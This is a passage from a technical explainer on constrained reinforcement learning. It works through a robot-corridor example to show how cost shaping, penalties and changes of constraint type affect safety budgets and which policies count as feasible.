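If the engineer adds the potential first and multiplies the result by $k$, the new budget is $k(d - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)])$. Achiam and colleagues derive the shift for rewards in an appendix, and their derivation works for any signal, including a cost.

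In the corridor, let the starting state have a potential of 0.4 and every other state a potential of 0. The step into the wet corridor now costs 0.6 and the step onto the dry route costs $-0.4$, so the expected cost is $p - 0.4$. If the budget stays at 0.5, every policy with $p \le 0.9$ passes, and the true expected cost can reach 0.9. The return of the best policy rises from 8.55 to 8.91, so the mistake looks like an improvement. The corrected budget is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, which restores the limit of $p = 0.5$. If the starting potential is 0.5 or more and the budget is not corrected, the constraint excludes no policies.

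A negative starting potential makes the uncorrected budget too strict. With a potential of $-0.4$, it allows only $p \le 0.1$, which is safe but lowers the best return to 8.19. However, engineers usually shape a cost to rise as the agent approaches danger, so they give dangerous states a high potential and safe states a potential near zero. If no potential is negative, forgetting the correction can loosen the budget but never tighten it.

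Scaling the cost without scaling the budget can make the constraint too strict or too loose. Doubling the cost alone cuts the limit to $p = 0.25$, as in the first section, while halving it lets every policy pass. If the engineer doubles the cost and then adds the potential of 0.4, the correct budget is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Leaving it at 0.5 gives $p \le 0.45$, which is nearly right, but only because failing to double the budget and failing to subtract the potential almost cancel.

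An engineer can avoid the correction for shaping by choosing a potential that averages zero over the starting states, or by training on the shaped cost but checking the original cost against the budget.

The conditions on episode endings from the previous section still apply. If the final potential is not zero, the leftover term depends on the policy, so no single change to the budget corrects it in general.

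The discount factor needs particular care, because designers often state a budget as a plain count, such as 25 collisions per episode, while the learner discounts. If the shaping term contains $\gamma$ but the total does not, an episode of $N$ steps collects

$$\gamma\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The last term reduces the total cost for each step spent in a state with a high potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$, spending 1,000 steps in states with a potential of 1 reduces the total by about 10, enough to offset ten collisions. A cost with an undiscounted budget needs the undiscounted shaping term $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, even if the reward is discounted.

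### Several starting states and budgets at every state

Some safety limits apply to quantities other than the expected total cost from the usual start. The table gives equivalent limits for these, under the same conditions on endings and discounting.

| Limit on the original cost | Equivalent limit on $kC + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
|---|---|
| Expected total at most $d$ | $kd - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$ |
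| Expected total at most $d$ from every state $s$ | $kd - \Phi(s)$, a different number for each state |
| Total above $d$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes | $kd - \Phi(s_0)$ for each episode, with the same $\alpha$ |
| Average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of totals at most $d$ | $kd - \Phi(s_0)$, if all starting states have the same potential |
| Cost of every single step at most $d$ | $kd + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, a different number for each move |

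Suppose half the robot's trips start at a front door with a potential of 1.2 and half at a back door with a potential of 0. The choice of routes is the same from both doors, and all other potentials are 0. The average starting potential is 0.6, so the corrected budget is $-0.1$. This budget is correct for the average over both doors, even though it is negative.

The average budget of $-0.1$ fails if the designer wants the limit to hold at each door. From the front door, the shaped cost is $p - 1.2$, which is below $-0.1$ even if the robot always takes the wet corridor. From the back door, no policy meets the budget, not even one that always stays dry. The front door needs a budget of $-0.7$ and the back door needs $0.5$. The designer also has to recalculate the average if the share of starts at each door changes.

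Even with a corrected budget, the best feasible policy still depends on which door the agent starts from. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy that remembers its starting state can be optimal for every starting distribution, but that finding it requires solving a separate problem for each starting state.

A budget can also change during an episode, even without shaping. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. Half the time, chance puts the agent in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that gives a reward of 20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states, and a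 safer option that gives a reward of 10. Choosing the higher reward gives an average of $0.5 \times (20\% + 10\%) = 15\%$, which exceeds the limit, so the agent has to take the safer option. But an agent that started at the point of choice could take the higher reward, because 10% is within the limit.

Chong and colleagues resolve this by giving the point of choice its own limit of 5%, which is what remains after allowing for the bad region. They concede that such leftover limits can be unsatisfying because they depend on events that can no longer happen, and that the limits can be unreasonably loose at unlikely states.

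Haviv's limit applies to a long-run average, so shaping the cost requires no correction to the limit. An undiscounted potential adds only $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the total over $T$ steps, and this difference divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Scaling the cost still requires scaling the limit.

Some methods track the remaining budget explicitly. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), the policy takes the current budget as an input and outputs an action and the budget for the next step. If the cost is shaped but not scaled, the right budget in each state is the original one minus that state's potential. Keeping the original budgets therefore makes the constraint most lenient in the states with the highest potential.

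### Limits on probability and tail risk

When every episode starts in the same state, shaping lowers every episode's total cost by the same amount. Lowering the threshold by that amount therefore corrects a limit on single episodes, and the fraction of episodes allowed to exceed it stays the same. The same correction works for tail-risk limits such as conditional value at risk, which is the average total cost over the worst 5% (or another chosen fraction) of episodes.

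With two doors, the average correction no longer works. Suppose the designer wants few trips to cost more than 0.5, and uses the threshold of $-0.1$ calculated above. A wet trip from the front door costs 1 but passes, because its shaped total is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. A dry trip from the back door costs nothing but fails, because its shaped total is 0. A robot that always stays dry and one that always goes through the wet corridor would both appear to exceed the limit on half their trips. The tail-risk limit also rejects the robot that always stays dry, because the worst tenth of its shaped totals averages 0, which is above the threshold. Adding each episode's own starting potential back to its total before applying either limit fixes both problems.

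Redistributing a cost over next states is harder to repair. Suppose the wet corridor costs 10 on one in ten trips through it and nothing on the others, instead of 1 every time. The expected cost stays the same, so a budget on the average needs no change. But if the policy takes the corridor on half of its trips ($p = 0.5$), the share of all trips that cost more than 0.5 falls from 50% to 5%, which makes a limit on that share easier to meet. The average cost of the worst tenth of trips rises from 1 to 5, so a limit on that average becomes harder to meet.

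### Proofs that need non-negative costs

Shaped costs can be negative, and some safety results rely on costs that never are. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate seven common kinds of constraint to one another and assume throughout that costs lie between 0 and 1. One of their lemmas turns a limit on an episode's total into a check at every step. The program keeps a remaining budget $\eta$, which starts at $d$, and updates it after each cost $c$:

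$$\eta_{\text{next}} = \frac{\eta - c}{\gamma}.$$

If costs are non-negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, because a budget that falls below zero stays below zero.

With shaping, a remaining budget that has gone negative can recover. Suppose each trip may cost up to 1, so that the wet corridor is allowed, and give the wet corridor a potential of 0.5 and all other states 0. Entering the corridor now costs $1 + 0.45 = 1.45$. This exceeds the remaining budget of 1, so the check rejects the route. If the robot had continued, the remaining budget would have fallen to $-0.5$, but leaving the corridor would have subtracted 0.5 from the cost and brought the remaining budget back to 0. Adding the current state's potential to the remaining budget repairs the check, because the sum is the true remaining budget at every step.

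Wachi and colleagues also use the expected number of visits to unsafe states as an upper bound on the probability of ever visiting one. This bound no longer holds after shaping. With the starting potential of 0.4 and $p = 0.5$, the expected shaped cost is 0.1, but the robot enters the wet corridor on half its trips. Treating the shaped cost as a bound would therefore underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of five.

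### Why small errors matter more under a budget

So far the costs have been exact, but in practice programs estimate them, and the consequences of errors depend on whether there is a budget. In *Exact finite approximations of average-cost countable Markov Decision Processes*, Leizarowitz and Shwartz (2007) replace a problem with infinitely many states with a finite one. They note that small errors in calculating the finite problem's costs lead at worst to a suboptimal policy if there are no constraints, but can lead to constraint violations if there are.

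In the corridor example, a robot that underestimates the short route's return by 5% still prefers that route and loses nothing. But if it underestimates the wet corridor's cost by 5%, it chooses $p \approx 0.526$ and exceeds the budget. The best feasible policy usually uses the whole budget, so any underestimate of its cost leads to a violation.

Overestimating the cost can leave no feasible policy. Suppose the designer allows no wet trips, so the budget is 0, and the program wrongly estimates the dry route's cost as 0.01. Every policy then appears to break the constraint. An error in the budget correction can have the same effect. With a starting potential of 0.4, the correct budget is $-0.4$, and a budget of $-0.41$ would rule out even the dry route.

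Many methods therefore need some slack between the cost and the budget. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020), for example, presents an algorithm that modifies its cost constraints to control overspending, and assumes that some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit. The dry route satisfies this assumption when the budget is 0.5, but no policy does when the budget is 0.

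### Two uses of cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues shape the cost in order to create a safety margin. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), updates a neural-network policy in small steps and uses approximations to keep each new policy within budget. They prove that an idealised update can exceed the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old policy. With their settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, this comes to about 5,600 times $\epsilon$, while their budgets range from 0.1 to 10. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be relied on alone.

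To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a small neural network's prediction of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. This term is not a potential difference, and adding it changes the feasible set, as intended. Because the term is never negative, any policy that keeps the shaped cost within budget also keeps the original cost within budget, however poor the predictions are. They are right to leave the budget unchanged, because raising it to compensate would remove the margin.

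"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO nearly met the cost limits even without shaping. Shaping generally brought the original cost closer to its limit or below it, and almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors.

The margin lowers the best return the robot can achieve. If the added term raised the cost of the wet corridor from 1 to 1.25, the robot could use that corridor on only 40% of trips, and its best return would be 8.46. If the designer also required a return of at least 8.5, no policy would be acceptable.

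Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a true potential. They describe forbidden behaviour as a pattern, such as moving left, right, left and right again, and detect it with a finite automaton, a simple machine whose state records how much of the pattern the agent has completed. The original cost arrives only when the pattern is complete. To give the learner earlier warning, they add $\beta(\gamma\Phi(q') - \Phi(q))$, where $q$ and $q'$ are successive automaton states, $\beta$ is a weight and

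$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{T(q)/b}.$$

Here $T(q)$ is the expected number of steps until the next violation under the current policy, and $b$ is the episode length divided by the budget. The potential approaches 1 as a violation gets closer. Quint and colleagues re-estimate the potential between episodes and keep it fixed within each one.

They choose this form to preserve the optimal policies of the constrained problem, and cite the theorem about rewards. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, they set the budget at 25 and describe no adjustment for the starting potential. If the algorithm compares the shaped cost with the budget, the budget should be $25 - \beta\Phi(q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the automaton's starting state. With $\beta = 1$ the omission matters little, because the potential never exceeds 1 and so the error is at most 4% of the budget. But policies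 that commit violations sooner get a looser budget, because their starting potential is higher.

The discount factor could matter more. Suppose the 25 is an undiscounted count, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the potential averages 0.5 over a 1,000-step episode. The refund described earlier would then offset about five violations. Quint and colleagues report violations as the original environment counts them, so their published results would show any such excess.

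Those results give only modest support for cost shaping. In the Safety Gym tasks, it improved return at a given cost only when the penalty on cost was small and cost was therefore high. Including the automaton's state in the policy's input helped more consistently. Quint and colleagues also tested eight combinations of Atari game and constraint, subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and setting no budget. The setting with the fewest violations used the shaped cost in three of the eight combinations, and the setting with the highest reward used it in three.

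Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the problem by shaping only the reward. Their costs stay 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a designer can still read each budget as a limit on a discounted probability of failure. But the learner gets no early warning of violations, which Quint and colleagues wanted the shaped cost to provide.

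## Replacing a constraint with a penalty or another constraint

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a reward and cannot enforce a separate cost budget. To use one on a constrained problem, engineers often drop the constraint and subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. A theorem shows that, with the right multiple, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The two problems can still have different optimal policies, as they do in the corridor.

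### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

The penalised objective is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. When $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $R - \lambda C$.

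The maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies is at least the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has $J_C \le d$ and the penalty term cannot reduce its return. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this maximum. The duality gap is the amount by which the minimized maximum exceeds the best feasible return.

In the corridor, with a budget of 0.5,

$$L(p,\lambda) = 8.1 + 0.5\lambda + (0.9 - \lambda)\,p.$$

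The maximum is $9 - 0.5\lambda$ for a multiplier below 0.9 and $8.1 + 0.5\lambda$ for one above 0.9. It is smallest at $\lambda = 0.9$, where it is 8.55. This equals the return of the best feasible policy, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs that meets Slater's condition, which requires some policy to cost strictly less than the budget. The proof represents each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of another policy. If a budget of 0 allows a return of 8.1 and a budget of 1 allows 9, a budget of 0.5 must therefore allow at least 8.55. The best return is thus a concave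 function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero. The multiplier is the slope of that function, so in the corridor an extra unit of budget raises the best return by 0.9.

The result assumes a single known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the designer plans for the worst case. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a point. The averaging argument fails in this example because a policy that produces the averaged frequencies under one set of probabilities may not produce them under another.

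### Equal values but different policies

Paternain and colleagues described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, in the sense that both trace out the same trade-offs between return and cost. Two years later, the same four researchers showed that a designer can learn little about policies from this equivalence. In the corridor, any multiplier below 0.9 gives $p = 1$, which is over budget, and any multiplier above 0.9 gives $p = 0$, which leaves the budget unused. At exactly 0.9 every policy ties, including those over budget, so no multiplier singles out $p = 0.5$.

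Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a monitoring task with the same defect. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. If the multipliers for both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and neglects at least one region. If either exceeds 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger multiplier. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal. They prove that the best feasible policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the right multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too.

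Ties between optimal policies of the penalised problem are expected to be common. When only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the penalised problem still has a deterministic optimal policy, so at the right multiplier it has at least two optimal policies. If it has only one at that multiplier, that policy also solves the constrained problem.

The size of the loss depends on the budget. Paternain and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that could reach its goal over an unsafe bridge or take a longer path over a safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learned to take the safe bridge. The best feasible policy would have used the unsafe bridge on 1% of trips, so always avoiding it loses very little. In the corridor, where the budget allows the agent to get wet on half of all trips, always staying dry lowers the return from 8.55 to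 8.1.

### When a fixed penalty is exact

If the designer will not tolerate any wet trips, the budget is 0 and a fixed penalty works. Any multiplier above 0.9 makes $p = 0$, the only feasible policy, the only optimal one as well. Slater's condition fails here but the duality gap is still zero, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for a zero gap.

The same holds in any problem with finitely many states and actions, non-negative costs and at least one policy that incurs no cost. Let $J_0$ be the best return at zero cost. A multiplier is large enough if

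$$\lambda > \frac{J(\pi) - J_0}{J_C(\pi)}$$

for every deterministic policy with a positive cost. There are finitely many such policies, so some finite multiplier exceeds all these ratios. It may have to be large when harm is rare. If the wet corridor causes a cost of 1 on only one trip in a thousand, its expected cost is 0.001 and the multiplier has to exceed 900. With a multiplier of 100, which an engineer might think severe, the robot would take the wet corridor every time.

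When actions are continuous, there may be no finite multiplier that is large enough. Suppose the robot can choose how fast to drive, and a speed of $x$ between 0 and 1 adds $\sqrt{x}$ to its return and $x$ to its expected cost. For any multiplier $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, the best speed is $1/(4\lambda^2)$, which gets closer to zero as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it.

Regularisation reverses both results in the corridor. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ and a penalty $\lambda$, the robot's best policy is

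$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 0.9)/\alpha}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$ this gives a unique optimal policy with $p = 0.5$, so the penalty now reproduces the best policy within the average budget. But $p$ is positive for every finite penalty, so a finite penalty can no longer enforce zero tolerance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the robot still takes the wet corridor on 1.6% of its trips.

### Calculating a penalty for unsafe endings

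The multiplier that makes a penalty exact depends on the task reward, which may change. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) calculate a penalty that depends only on the range of the rewards and on the environment. They consider undiscounted tasks in which reaching an unsafe state ends the episode. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every state. This definition still applies when some risk is unavoidable, but it cannot express a tolerance such as "at most 5%".

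Their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, take the state where their chances differ most; $C$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If long episodes are possible, the agent has more to gain by ending one early in an unsafe state, so the penalty must be larger. The penalty must also be larger if actions have little influence on safety, because avoiding harm then changes the expected penalty only slightly.

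In the paper's example, each step gives a reward of $-1$, and the agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. If the unsafe state also gives $-1$, the agent goes there because the episode ends sooner. The formula gives a threshold of $-2$ for the unsafe state's reward, and with any reward below that the agent goes to the goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a reward below $\bar R$ always leads to a safe policy. They also state that a reward above it always leads to an unsafe one, which is too strong. If reaching the goal in the example earned 10, the formula would give $-22$, but the route to the goal would be worth 9, and the agent would prefer it even if the unsafe state gave only $-1$. The formula therefore gives a large enough penalty, but not always the smallest one that works. It also requires $C$ to be above zero. Taken literally, the definition makes $C$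 zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in a building with two dry routes, so it should exclude such pairs.

Calculating $C$ and $D$ requires knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm uses the difference between the learner's highest and lowest value estimates so far. This amounts to setting $C = 1$, which is right only when each action has a single possible outcome in a given state. In noisy environments, the algorithm relies on the penalty growing as accidents lower the value estimates, which the theorem does not cover.

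### Penalties that grow with the excess

Penalising the square of the overspend also breaks the tie in the corridor, but on its own it leaves the robot over budget. For $p$ above 0.5, the robot maximises $8.1 + 0.9p - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(p - 0.5)^2$, so it chooses $p = 0.5 + 0.9/\kappa$, which is 0.59 when $\kappa = 10$. The robot overspends at every finite $\kappa$ because a small enough overspend adds more reward than penalty.

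In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add a squared penalty and keep the original constraint and its multiplier. The penalty and its slope are zero at every feasible policy. They prove that the same policies satisfy the KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, with or without the penalty. The feasible set and the best feasible policy stay the same, and the penalty only speeds up the return to the budget after a violation. In the corridor at $\lambda = 0.9$, it removes the policies above 0.5 from the tie but leaves those below.

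*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the linear penalty. Near the budget, this term penalizes total costs below it as well as above it. In the corridor, the linear terms cancel at $\lambda = 0.9$ and leave only the squared term, so $p = 0.5$ is the unique best policy. This does not contradict the result that no Markov reward can single out $p = 0.5$, because a squared total cost is not a sum of per-step rewards. The learner has to know the policy's overall cost to work out how much each step should count.

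### Adding the multiplier or the budget to the state

In practice, engineers seldom fix the multiplier. Primal-dual methods raise it when the measured cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\}.$$

In the corridor example, the multiplier starts at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.4$, and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each update. It takes the wet corridor for five rounds while the multiplier climbs to 1.0. It then stays dry for a round, the multiplier falls to 0.8, and after that the robot alternates between wet and dry. The average cost over these later rounds is 0.5 and the average return is 8.55, as desired. But if the engineer stops training and saves the current policy, the robot will either always take the wet corridor or never take it.

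Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier after training. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for each value. In use, the multiplier tracks how far the agent has exceeded its cost limits, and changes in the multiplier switch the agent between behaviours. They prove that the long-run average cost stays within its limit with probability one, and that the long-run average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's cost can lie from its limit. The proof requires that some policy stays strictly within every limit and that the measurements in each round are unbiased.

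In a test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Ordinary primal-dual training can also be left running, but it has to relearn the policy whenever the multiplier changes. In the three-state monitoring task, that policy took about 8,000 rounds to switch after the multiplier crossed the threshold, which made the temporary violations larger.

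With this method, the robot alternates instead of choosing by coin toss. A designer who objects to randomised policies but accepts wet trips half the time could use it to get the full 8.55. It doesn't help a designer who wants a limit on each trip.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. The reward stays the same while the remaining budget is at least zero, and becomes minus infinity once the agent has exceeded the budget. The agent needs to see the remaining budget because a risky action at the same location may be allowed on one trip and not on another. If costs are never negative, the new problem is equivalent to requiring every episode to stay within budget with probability one. It is not equivalent to requiring the average cost to stay within the same budget. With a limit of 0.5 per trip, a single wet trip exceeds the budget, so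 only $p = 0$ satisfies the constraint and the return is 8.1.

A program has to replace the infinite penalty with a large finite one, so the earlier arithmetic for rare harms applies. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) avoids infinite values by penalizing the agent for the change in a potential of its accumulated cost. These penalties telescope to a term that depends on the final total. That leftover term would be a mistake in ordinary shaping, but here it discourages the agent from exceeding the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also tracks the accumulated cost in the state, and uses penalties for limits on expected cost, the probability of exceeding a cost limit, and tail risk.

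Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, put the rule directly into the reward. They add the cost so far to a prediction of the future cost. If the sum is within the limit, the reward stays the same, and otherwise it becomes a large negative number. Because learning needs a smooth function, they then replace this rule with a weight that multiplies the reward:

$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d - 1}\left(1 - b^{\,\text{total} - d}\right).$$

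The paper illustrates this method with $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, but does not prove that the new problem is equivalent to the constrained one. The weight is about 2/3 at a total of 24 and zero at 25, so a policy that uses its whole budget, as the best feasible policy often does, gets no credit for the reward it earns at that point. Multiplying by the weight also assumes that rewards are positive. At a total of 26 the weight is about $-2$, which turns a reward of $-1$ for wasting time into a reward of about 2.

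### Seven kinds of constraint

An engineer may also keep a constraint but change its type, usually because the available algorithm handles only one type. Wachi and colleagues compare seven types of constraint. The table applies each type to the corridor, with every limit set to 0.5, the wet corridor as the unsafe state, and undiscounted costs.

| What the constraint limits | Feasible policies |
|---|---|
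| Expected total cost | $p \le 0.5$ |
| Expected number of visits to unsafe states | $p \le 0.5$ |
| Probability of ever visiting an unsafe state | $p \le 0.5$ |
| Expected cost at each step, with a limit that may vary by step | $p \le 0.5$ |
| Total cost of every episode | $p = 0$ |
| Cost of every single step, with one fixed limit | $p = 0$ |
| Cost of every single step, with a limit that may vary by step | $p = 0$ |

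Wachi and colleagues say that one type of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first type, some constraint of the second has the same feasible set. They call the second type a conservative approximation if its feasible set always lies inside the original one. A conservative approximation is safe, but the definition doesn't limit how many good policies it excludes.

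The next table shows what the main conversions do to the feasible set, assuming that costs are never negative.

| Conversion | Feasible set | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to expected total cost | Stays the same | Cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere |
| Total of every episode to cost of every step | Stays the same | The limit at each step is the remaining budget |
| Zero cost in every episode to zero expected cost | Stays the same | The expected cost is exactly zero |
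| Probability of any visit to expected visits | Shrinks or stays the same | Same limit, no discounting |
| Expected total to total of every episode | Shrinks or stays the same | Same limit |
| Total of every episode to expected total | Grows or stays the same | Same limit |
| Expected total to expected cost at each step | Can shrink or grow | Limits are fixed in advance |
| Any constraint to a fixed penalty | Grows to include every policy | Only the penalty discourages violations |

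Wachi and colleagues list the conversion from expected total cost to expected cost at each step as an exact transformation. In their proof, the limit at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy being judged. In general, no set of fixed limits allows exactly the same policies as a total budget. Suppose the robot passes two wet corridors and enters them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. A total budget of 0.5 allows every pair with $p_1 + p_2 \le 0.5$, which is a triangle on a graph, while fixed limits on each step allow a rectangle. Limits of 0.25 each exclude the acceptable policy that enters the first corridor with probability 0.5 and never enters the second. Limits of 0.5 each allow a total of 1.

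### From the probability of harm to expected visits

A limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to optimise directly, because it is not a sum over steps. The usual conversion relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the steps of an episode, it gives

$$P(\text{any visit}) \;\le\; \sum_{h} P(s_h \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits}].$$

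Any policy that keeps the expected number of visits to unsafe states within a limit also keeps the probability of at least one visit within that limit, because the probability can't exceed the expected number. Replacing the probability constraint with one on expected visits can still rule out acceptable policies, because an episode with four unsafe steps counts four times toward the expected number but only once toward the probability.

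Suppose the wet corridor is four steps long, and the designer raises the reward at its end so that the short route is still worth 9. If at most 20% of trips may enter the corridor, the best feasible policy has $p = 0.2$ and a return of 8.28. The expected number of visits is $4p$, so a limit of 0.2 on that number requires $p \le 0.05$ and reduces the best return to 8.145.

A designer can avoid this loss by adding one bit to the state that records whether the agent has already been in an unsafe state, and assigning a cost only to the first visit. The expected cost then equals the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. The bit is unnecessary if unsafe states end the episode, as they do in the work of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

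Discounting can make the conversion unsafe. If the robot reaches a one-step wet corridor after ten steps and the discount factor is 0.9, a visit counts for only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A limit of 0.2 discounted visits per trip, on average, then allows the robot to enter the corridor on up to 57% of its trips.

### Limits on every trajectory

Much recent work starts from the complaint that an average budget allows individual trajectories to violate the limit even under an optimal policy, as half the trips in the corridor do. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept average budgets for battery use or wear, but argue that the only acceptable target for collisions with people is zero. They also point out that researchers often tune the budget like any other training setting, although it is supposed to define the problem.

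Wagner and colleagues replace "never enter an unsafe state" with "expected discounted cost equals zero". Because costs cannot be negative, the same policies satisfy both conditions. This equivalence holds only when the expected cost must be exactly zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to cause a collision at step 500 has an expected cost of less than 0.007, so a cost close to zero does not imply a low probability of harm.

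An exact conversion also does not ensure that an algorithm finds the best policy. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which Constrained Policy Optimization, with the cost limit set to zero, lowers the cost by avoiding a state where one of the actions is unsafe. It never finds the better policy, which enters that state and takes the safe action to earn a reward. Their own idealised update requires only a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction at each step. They prove that in finite problems it converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return at that cost. The version they run on neural networks has only local guarantees.

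Other researchers use reachability analysis, a method from control theory. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, define a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates the constraint, and give each starting state the value

$$V_h^{\pi}(s_0) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t).$$

This maximum is at most zero exactly when the trajectory never violates the constraint, so a condition on every future step becomes a condition on the starting state. If the environment is deterministic and some policy can keep the agent safe from its starting state, the new problem is equivalent to the original. From other starting states, the policy minimises the worst violation.

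To learn these values, Li and colleagues add a discount factor $\gamma_h$ and note that the learned values approach the true ones as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. When $\gamma_h$ is below 1, an unsafe state can have a learned value that counts as safe. Suppose the current state has $h = -1$ and every action leads to a state where $h$ stays at 0.05 forever. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, the learned value of the current state would be $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.05 = -0.055$, so the state would count as safe even though a violation at the next step is unavoidable.

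Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine task and safety in one value function by capping the task value at the safety value. They prove that learning converges in finite problems and that the resulting policy stays within its safe set. However, their safety value averages over random next states, and this average can be positive even when some outcomes are unsafe. If half the outcomes are safe by a margin of 1 and half are unsafe by 0.5, the average margin is 0.25. The cap also requires reward and safety margin to be on comparable scales. Doubling every reward, which doesn't change the best policy in an ordinary problem, can change which of the two values is smaller and therefore how the agent behaves.

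A limit at every state can also require a different multiplier at each state. Suppose the wet corridor saves the robot 0.9 from the front door and 3 from the back door, and the designer allows wet trips half the time from each. The multiplier must then be 0.9 at the front door and 3 at the back door. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to output these multipliers, and prove under standard assumptions that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method settles on is feasible and optimal. They argue that a single multiplier is too lenient in dangerous states and too strict in safe ones. When the limit is zero, this argument is about ease of learning, because in a finite problem one sufficiently large multiplier gives the right policies from every door. In this example, any multiplier above 3 is large enough.

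*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) keeps the average budget and adds a second constraint. For each action the policy might take, a search looks for a nearby action that brings the predicted cost closer to the limit, and the new constraint requires that the search find none. Liu and colleagues prove that every policy feasible under the new constraint was already feasible, and that the old optimum remains optimal if it satisfies that constraint. In the corridor, the old optimum does not satisfy it. Each wet trip exceeds the limit by itself, so the search would find the dry route if that route is among its candidates, and only $p = 0$ would satisfy the constraint. For a policy within the safe set, the added constraint is inactive only if every action the policy takes is within the limit by itself, although Liu and colleagues describe it as inactive for any policy in that set.

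## Spreading an end-of-episode signal over individual steps

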